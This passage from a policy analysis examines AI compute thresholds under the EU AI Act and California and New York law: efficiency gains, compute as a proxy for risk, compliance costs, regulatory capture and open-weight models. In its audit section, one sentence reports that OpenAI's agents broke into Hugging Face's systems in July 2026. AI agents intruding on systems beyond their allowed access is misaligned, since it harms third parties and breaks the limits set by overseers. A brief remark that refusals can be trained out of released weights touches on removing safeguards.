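Whether it is a mistake to cover such firms depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that standard, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be far behind, and a fixed threshold will cover it needlessly. But if lawmakers are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that model doesn't become safe when better ones overtake it. A rising number of covered models may then mean that more models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler conclude that it isn't obvious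 whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models pose little risk, or a growing burden on smaller firms, is a reason to raise it.

### How capable models fall below the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

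C(t) = C(0) / g^t

where C(0) is the compute needed at the start. Take a capability that first required 10^26 operations, and let g be 3. Two years later it requires 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. After a third year it requires about 3.7 × 10^24 and is below both.

Estimates of g vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that it was about 4. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual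 improvements on small models and could account for a total gain of less than a hundredfold over the same 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the remaining gain to improvements that raise efficiency more in bigger models, which would mean that efficiency has risen faster for large developers than for small ones.

These differences affect how long a threshold lasts. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 17 months if g is 5.3, in just over two years if g is 3, and in more than five years if g is 1.5. A legislature that revisits its threshold every three years might be in time or much too late, depending on which estimate is right.

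*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that extra computation at the time of use, which the legal totals leave out, could also make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. The extra computation eventually stops helping much unless researchers find new ways to apply it. Adding it to the legal total would be awkward, since a model's status would then depend on what its users do with it.

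### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known critique of compute thresholds, raises many of these problems. Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. She calls the thresholds, as governments have written them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

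Hooker also observed that no model then in use met the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. She took this to mean that the order was based on a belief about future models and did little to examine the harms of existing ones. Her observation was soon out of date, since Grok 3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, but the order had been revoked by then.

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. They argue that a crude proxy is still good enough for an initial filter that picks out which models to examine. Tests of those models would then determine which precautions a developer must take. The EU similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users, although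 user numbers don't directly measure how harmful a platform is.

This is a good answer to the objection that a threshold covers harmless models, because later tests can show that they are harmless. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to test those. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25, but California's law has no equivalent.

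The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how little compute fine-tuning uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which builds on Hooker's essay, notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training and counts this among the ways training totals fail to reflect risk. Heim and Koessler give a similar figure, usually around 1%, but recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it barely changes the total and developers would have to measure every new version again. Their advice is sensible if regulators test the fine-tuned model later, but a model that never reaches the threshold gets no such test.

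### What models from 2025 and 2026 show

Among ordinary language models, compute is still a fairly good indicator of capability. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute was already known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is tolerable for a filter meant to separate very large models from much smaller ones. However, Epoch left less efficient models out of its calculations, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

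The same check shows that a model below a compute threshold can perform like one above it. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with about 7.9 × 10^24 operations, somewhat below the EU threshold, but scored as expected for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2, also Chinese, scored like a model trained with more than four times as much compute.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weaken the relationship further. Epoch didn't use its method on them, because their scores may be related to training compute in a different way. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is the clearest case. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, V3 took

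6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as V3's training to bring the total up to the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well in mathematics and coding as OpenAI's o1, which Epoch believes was above 10^25.

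Other Chinese developers pass the EU threshold. ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei all have models on Epoch's list, with estimates between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25. None of these is close to 10^26, the threshold that California, New York and South Korea chose. By public estimates in mid-2025, that higher threshold covered no Chinese model, including those good enough to compete with American ones.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, defended thresholds on the grounds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern, but a threshold of 10^25 would probably still have caught it, so it undermines ranking models by compute more than using compute as a filter. DeepSeek's R1 is a bigger problem for the filter, because thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 both missed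 it.

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how well compute predicts the capabilities of models from 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Developers may have spent their money on things other than larger runs, or they may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

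### Late entrants and the public

A firm that trains its first 10^25-operation model in 2028 will be well behind the leaders and may have spent less than $2 million on computing. In the EU, it will still owe broadly the same duties as Google. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. California's rules are less of a burden for late entrants because firms with less revenue have lighter duties.

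Better algorithms instead help developers that arrive later. In California, a large developer that passed 10^26 operations in 2025 remains subject to the rules, while a newcomer might match that developer's 2025 model two years later with a ninth of the compute and not be covered. The newcomer gets this advantage only because it arrived later, even though its model may be equally dangerous.

When a threshold covers too many models, the public learns something about more of them, but the regulator has to spread its staff over hundreds of models and may read the reports on the most dangerous ones less carefully. When a capable model falls below the threshold, the public loses the information about it altogether. If someone then uses that model to help carry out a serious cyberattack, SB 53 doesn't require its developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services unless the developer has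 trained another model above the threshold.

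## What does compliance cost, and does it favour the largest firms?

As training gets cheaper, more small developers will pass the compute thresholds, and compliance costs will matter far more to them than to Google. Critics argue that the rules therefore protect the largest developers from competition, and some suspect that this is why those developers support the rules. Published estimates suggest that compliance costs little compared with building a frontier model, but the estimates are rough, and most leave out the costs of security and delay, which could exceed the cost of the paperwork.

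### What developers have to pay for

A developer has to document its model, test it for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft, pay any outside auditors and have lawyers check what it publishes. The only official American estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers covers little more than documentation. It comes from a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, but never finalised.

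The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that a company notify the bureau each quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then ask about the company's security, control of model weights and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. If it covered 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months' work for one person.

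The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large technology firms, objected that the bureau's figure of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work involved. It offered no figure of its own, but asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter (CCIA, 2024). Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the bureau never converted its hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists advising California used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. The highest estimate Rinehart found was $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company that will probably never train such a model.

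Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, which Rinehart takes as a sign that officials set their figures too low. This is weak evidence, because the answers are chatbots' guesses and two of the three are close to the official estimate. The past record of such estimates is a better reason to doubt the bureau's number. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart cites, found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

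Even if the 333 hours were exact, they would tell us little about rules that require testing. The American proposal asked companies to hand over the results of their safety tests but didn't require them to run any. The EU does require evaluations, and the most detailed estimate of their cost comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It breaks down the cost of complying for one model as follows:

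| Task | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society estimates that internal evaluation of the smallest model would occupy three operations and legal officers and two research scientists for three months, at San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third. It based its figures for external evaluation on conversations with experts and the cost of similar checks on cars and medical devices. It counts only work that a developer wouldn't otherwise do, so it leaves out the safety testing that leading companies already carried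 out.

The Future Society favours stricter rules and used its results to argue for them, but it also made some pessimistic assumptions, including that a model fails its first external evaluation and needs a second. A bigger problem is that it estimated costs for a European Parliament draft, not the final law. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), the final law adds cybersecurity and incident reporting requirements for models with systemic risk, and The Future Society has no separate figure for either. Cybersecurity could be the most expensive item, although a company that has spent hundreds of millions on a model would have reason to protect it from theft anyway.

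The percentages in the table also depend heavily on what counts as investment. For a model at 10^25 operations, The Future Society includes €192 million for chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse for later models or rent instead. Compliance would add around 15% to Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million, which covers only the computing for a single run. If we also count the €41 million that The Future Society allows for a year's staff, the share falls to about 2%. By late 2028, the same run may cost under $2 million to compute, and a small developer's compliance bill could then be more than half its computing bill.

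Several larger figures in the debate are for costs other than those of compute reporting or licensing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats estimates that the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistics office put the cost at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. The German estimate is for what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which have their own duties. The same source notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no cost figure.

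Estimates of compliance costs for high-risk systems differ partly because people disagree about what companies would have spent without the law. A quality management system, a company's documented procedures for checking its own work, costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the Center for Data Innovation counted this as a cost of the law. Commission staff left it out, reasoning that most companies making AI systems already had one. Both could be right about different firms, since an established supplier of medical software probably has such a system, while a new company may have to build one.

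Audits are the hardest item to price, because developers and auditors are still working out what an audit involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes using deep access to non-public information to check a company's systems and safety claims. Practice has varied widely. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that another group, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. At the highest salary The Future Society assumed, five researchers would cost about €700,000 over four months, well above its estimate for external evaluation.

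Audits carry a risk of exposing trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could manage with less access. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, their number of queries and their access to a model's inner workings. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when measuring unfair treatment of two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. A company might therefore protect its secrets in some audits, but not all, by paying for more computing.

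### Who feels a fixed cost

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. If the duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue at a firm with $50 million in revenue and 0.01% at one with $20 billion. If each firm's profit before this cost is a tenth of its revenue, the duties would take 40% of the small firm's profit and 0.1% of the large firm's.

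The Future Society estimates that compliance costs grow by only about 70% when training compute rises a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. A small firm may also have to hire its first compliance lawyer, while a large one can give the work to existing staff. If some small firms then leave the market or never enter it, there will be fewer competitors.

Supporters of high thresholds argue instead that such thresholds give small firms a slight advantage, because only their largest rivals pay for compliance. According to Transformer, a slowly rising compute threshold leaves only a handful of the largest developers to comply, because training compute is closely tied to cost. Testing every model for danger instead would be "a death knell for many startups". The Commerce Department similarly certified that its rule would not significantly affect small entities, because it expected the rule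 to cover only well-resourced technology companies.

This seems right for California, where $2 million is less than 0.4% of revenue for any firm subject to the full duties. It is less convincing for the EU, where firms with low revenue get little relief. The firm most at risk is one that trains a model above 10^25 operations but earns little from it. Exempting smaller models does not help such a firm, which may also be the kind that could challenge the leaders.

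How much a fixed compliance cost matters depends on what else a challenger has to pay. A $2 million cost would not deter a start-up that must raise $500 million to compete, but it might deter one that can match last year's best models for $10 million. Fixed costs are therefore more likely to reduce competition among cheap models a year or two behind the leaders than at the frontier.

### Three studies of the EU's data-protection law

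The best evidence on how a European technology rule affects small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to firms of all sizes, with some relief for the smallest. Economists have studied its effects on which suppliers websites use, how many apps stay on sale and how much investors put into start-ups.

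*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU, and had mostly dropped small ones. Concentration among the suppliers, measured by adding up the squares of their market shares, rose 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. On this measure, three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market score 3,800, and the score rises to 4,600 if the smallest loses ten percentage points to the largest.

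By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had both returned to about their starting levels, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study counts the websites that use each supplier, not what they pay it, so it can't show how much revenue moved. It also has no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law.

The large suppliers gained because websites chose them, perhaps to avoid getting into trouble themselves if a supplier broke the law. A bank choosing an AI model could similarly prefer a developer with a published safety framework and an auditor's report, even if a smaller developer is exempt from producing either. The exemption would then save the smaller developer money, but it might still lose customers.

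Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by half. Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss by itself may not have harmed users much. The fall in entry matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter, and estimated that users' long-run benefit from apps fell by about a third.

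These effects are very large, and the law may not have caused all of them. The store served the whole world, so the study had no comparable market without the GDPR. Google also raised its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018 and for updates that November, which could have discouraged some of the same small developers.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared how investment in young technology companies changed in the EU and the United States after the law took effect. Relative to the change in the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. But if investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison counts it twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. American companies with European customers also had to obey the law, which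 could make the measured effect too small. The first results covered only a few months, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

Studies of costs across whole firms find smaller effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one that found technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data but their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data was a small part of their spending. The review describes the heavier burden on small firms as the most reliable finding and concludes that uniform duties favour large firms.

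These findings may not carry over to compute rules. The GDPR covers millions of organisations and limits their use of personal data, which many of them depended on, while compute rules cover perhaps a dozen developers and mostly require them to test their models and describe the results. The European studies are a better guide to what could happen if a fixed compute threshold came to cover hundreds of small developers than to the current effects of California's law.

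### Licences, delay and the 1962 drug law

A licensing rule can protect established firms even if applying is free. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million a month on staff and computing, and has to wait six months for permission to release its first model. The wait costs it $30 million, fifteen times the $2 million compliance bill in the earlier example, and its model is six months older when it reaches customers. An established developer also has to wait to release a new model, but it can keep selling its old one in the meantime.

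In the worst case, a regulator never approves a new firm. According to Townhall's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. But the board controlled who could fly which routes, so a closer parallel to AI licensing is a regulator that approves products for safety, as in American drug law.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing scheme for frontier AI, describes how US drug approval developed. An untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 gave it 180 days and required clinical trials to show that a drug was both safe and effective.

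Sam Peltzman's 1973 article *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* is the classic study of the 1962 amendments. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. The actual number fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16, while the prediction stayed close to the earlier level. He also looked at how quickly doctors stopped prescribing drugs that didn't work and concluded that the amendments had saved patients little money on useless medicines. Overall, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

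Critics argued that Peltzman blamed the law for too much of the fall. The number of new drugs had peaked in 1959, three years before the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent law in 1962. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the amendments, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, must have caused much of the decline, but the comparison still suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That estimate may be slightly too low, because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964.

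FDA officials also replied that the number of important new medicines had hardly changed, so the missing drugs were mostly minor. Doctors may also take longer than Peltzman assumed to notice that a drug doesn't work. And Peltzman's study estimates the effect of making an existing approval system stricter, so it doesn't show whether having no approval at all would be better, which is closer to the choice for AI. Before the law was tightened, the FDA had already kept the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market.

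The most relevant later study on competition is Thomas (1990), *Regulation and Firm Size*, which found that the stricter rules severely reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. This is good evidence that an approval rule can help large firms while reducing innovation overall. An AI licence might do less damage, because testing a model takes months while testing a drug can take years. But each month of delay also does more harm in a faster-moving industry.

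*Certified Safe* lists regulatory overhead among the five main challenges for its proposal. A developer would need authorisation before it starts training a very large model. It would then have to agree a list of requirements with the regulator and show that the finished model meets them before release. The computation threshold would spare most start-ups, but a new firm trying to reach the frontier would still have to wait before training and again before release.

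### Do large developers want the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over a law or regulator to make it serve the industry more than the public. A large developer could use such influence to impose costs on its rivals, or to keep the rules weak for everyone. Critics of AI regulation usually mean the first, and they often point to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

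In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If he had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, it is odd that he dropped the idea once OpenAI had more rivals to fear. The reversal is almost as odd if his motive was safety. The easiest explanation is that OpenAI had come to see approval as a threat to its own releases, though the change of government may also have influenced what he said.

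Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems lawmakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that overemphasise some goals. The interviews record informed opinion and can't show how often companies succeed in influencing regulation.

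The history of California's SB 53 fits the experts' fear fairly well. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared mid-sized firms. Anthropic supported the bill, but several trade groups still opposed it or asked for further changes. The committee noted that some of these groups might not have had time to respond to the latest version.

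Large developers have since become more willing to support state laws in public. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and called for a federal law too. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against the New York bill's sponsor. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

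Critics see the support as an attempt to entrench the leaders. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and a slower pace of development, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called it a likely "bid for regulatory capture". Townhall, which quotes Sacks, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit while a start-up can't. It also predicts that start-ups, unlike Anthropic, would fail to clear the threshold in a federal approval process tied to model size. But firms below the threshold wouldn't need approval, so start-ups would benefit from falling short. Townhall names Meta as the most exposed competitor, but Meta can afford an auditor, since it reported over $60 billion in profit last year.

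The state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic supported put most of their duties on companies with large revenues. This is strong evidence against the accusation that they wanted to burden small rivals, since a company with that aim would have reason to oppose exempting them. A subtler accusation is that the laws cost the supporters less than they cost large competitors without safety frameworks, because the supporters already had them. Supporting such a law could also help a company avoid a stricter one. But a company sincerely worried about dangerous models would support the same law, so we can't infer a company's motive from its support alone.

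In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices, which put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. In a statement that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company accepts this only in exchange for a strong national standard and would revise the text to leave more to the states. The newsletter replied that the draft fell well short of such a standard. The official also said that Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, a power the government could use against Anthropic itself.

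Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish as late as October 5, after each had publicly promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Mother Jones reports, however, that OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo's assessors can speak to, and that a second group can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

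A law requiring audits could reduce this control, but only if someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditors. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) warns that licensed verifiers who depend on fees from the firms they assess would face the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies. He adds that a small group of licensed verifiers could affect which companies succeed for reasons only loosely related to product quality.

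Governments can also favour large firms by consulting only them. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the Trump administration briefed a handful of companies on its framework for voluntary model reviews and told them it would not publish the text. Companies that weren't invited may stay out of the scheme because they don't know its terms. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticises an earlier plan for a working group of officials and industry executives, arguing that companies shouldn't help design their own oversight. Designing oversight without them is difficult, though, because most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

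Self-interest and concern about safety both seem to influence what the leading developers ask for. Anthropic's support for outside evaluation and for a power to block models goes further than one would expect from a company that only wanted to keep its costs down. But the leading developers have tended to ask for terms that suit them on who writes the evaluators' reports and how many states a company has to answer to. There is more evidence that they have sought lighter, more uniform rules than that they have sought rules heavy enough to stop small rivals.

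### Market shares so far

No published study appears to compare developers' market shares before and after the compute rules took effect. The available figures mostly predate the American laws. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, up from 12% in 2023. Google's share rose from 7% to 21%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

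The three companies' combined share of this spending rose from 69% to 88%. Most of the rise probably came before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and all of it came before California's law took effect in January 2026. The rules might have contributed to any further rise in 2026, but the trend was already under way. They are even less likely to explain why OpenAI lost share to Anthropic, since both companies have much the same duties.

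## What happens to open-weight models and to those who modify them?

Businesses that don't want to buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, and adapt it to their needs. Compute rules could reduce the supply of such models. When legislators wrote many of the duties, they had in mind hosted models, which stay on the developer's computers and serve customers over the internet.

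### Duties that assume a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, block a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. It can take down the download page, but anyone who already has the file can keep running and sharing it. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot restore them.

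Some legal duties are hard to fulfil for open-weight models, and others are pointless. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can ask a developer to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not reach the copies on other people's computers. California requires developers to report an incident within a set time after discovering it, but the developer of a downloaded model may never learn of it. The EU also expects developers to protect their riskiest models from theft, which serves no purpose when anyone can download the weights for free.

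A similar problem arises outside compute rules. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* discusses a California measure that requires labels on AI-generated content to be extremely difficult to remove. Someone with the model's weights can delete the labelling step in an afternoon. The measure applies only as far as technically feasible, which the post criticises because it could mean either that open-weight models are exempt or that nobody may publish them.

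A cautious company might keep a model closed even though no law forbids releasing it. If a regulator finds a danger in a hosted model, the developer can usually correct it. With an open-weight model, the developer can only make its next model safer, and it can't be sure that the regulator will accept that. If a company with $100 billion in turnover sees a 1% chance of the EU's maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover, the expected cost is $30 million, and giving a model away brings in little direct revenue. Nobody appears to have counted the releases that developers cancelled for this reason.

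### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies that modify a downloaded model need to know whether the law will treat them as if they had built it. The EU AI Act places duties on a model's "provider" but doesn't specify when a modifier becomes one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

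Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The line for anyone modifying it is

(3 × 10^25) / 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A firm that trains the model further becomes a provider if it uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but not if it uses 0.9 × 10^25. Because the EU already presumed that the original model posed systemic risk, a firm that becomes a provider takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

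Few firms are likely to do that much further training. It normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which for Llama 3.1 405B means over 5 trillion. Ordinary fine-tuning uses about 1% of the original compute, or 3 × 10^23 operations in this example. Reaching a third would take about 33 times as much and raise the computing cost from $200,000 to roughly $7 million at 2024 prices.

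The European Commission likewise writes, without giving a count, that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. The number could rise if more companies do their own long reinforcement learning runs on open-weight models.

The line is much cheaper to cross for small models. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations. A firm modifying a model of about that size reaches the line at 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which would have cost around $23,000 in 2024. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23, so many models are candidates. But the firm's duties are light. It has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary need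 to cover only the data it added.

The line can be lower when the original model's compute is secret. If a modifier doesn't know that compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example would then count as a provider, although it had used only half the compute needed to reach the line based on the model's actual compute.

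The discrepancy is far larger for models just below the systemic-risk threshold, where the substitute line is 3.3 × 10^22 operations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, so the real line is a third of that, or about 2.6 × 10^24. Someone who couldn't estimate the training compute would cross the substitute line with an ordinary fine-tune using 1% of it. In practice, an open-weight model's parameter count is public, and a rough figure for the amount of training data is enough to make an estimate. If the developer keeps even that figure secret, its model is legally riskier to build on.

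### What the open-source exemptions cover

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. All three exemptions end when the EU classes a model as posing systemic risk.

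To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the exemptions if it limits the model to research, demands a separate licence from companies with many users, or offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements to visitors. A developer can keep the exemptions while forbidding uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety.

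Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that the exemption for open models stops where frontier models start. Closed models never had this exemption, so above the threshold all developers owe the same documents. Open developers lose a small legal advantage there but are no worse off than closed ones. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 per model, which Meta would hardly notice, though a small company might. Duties to control a model's risks after release are a more plausible deterrent to releasing weights.

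### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer could qualify for an exemption from the main duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model would have a hazardous capability, taking into account modifications after training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis confirms that a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* states that when someone else modified a model, the requirements fell on the original developer.

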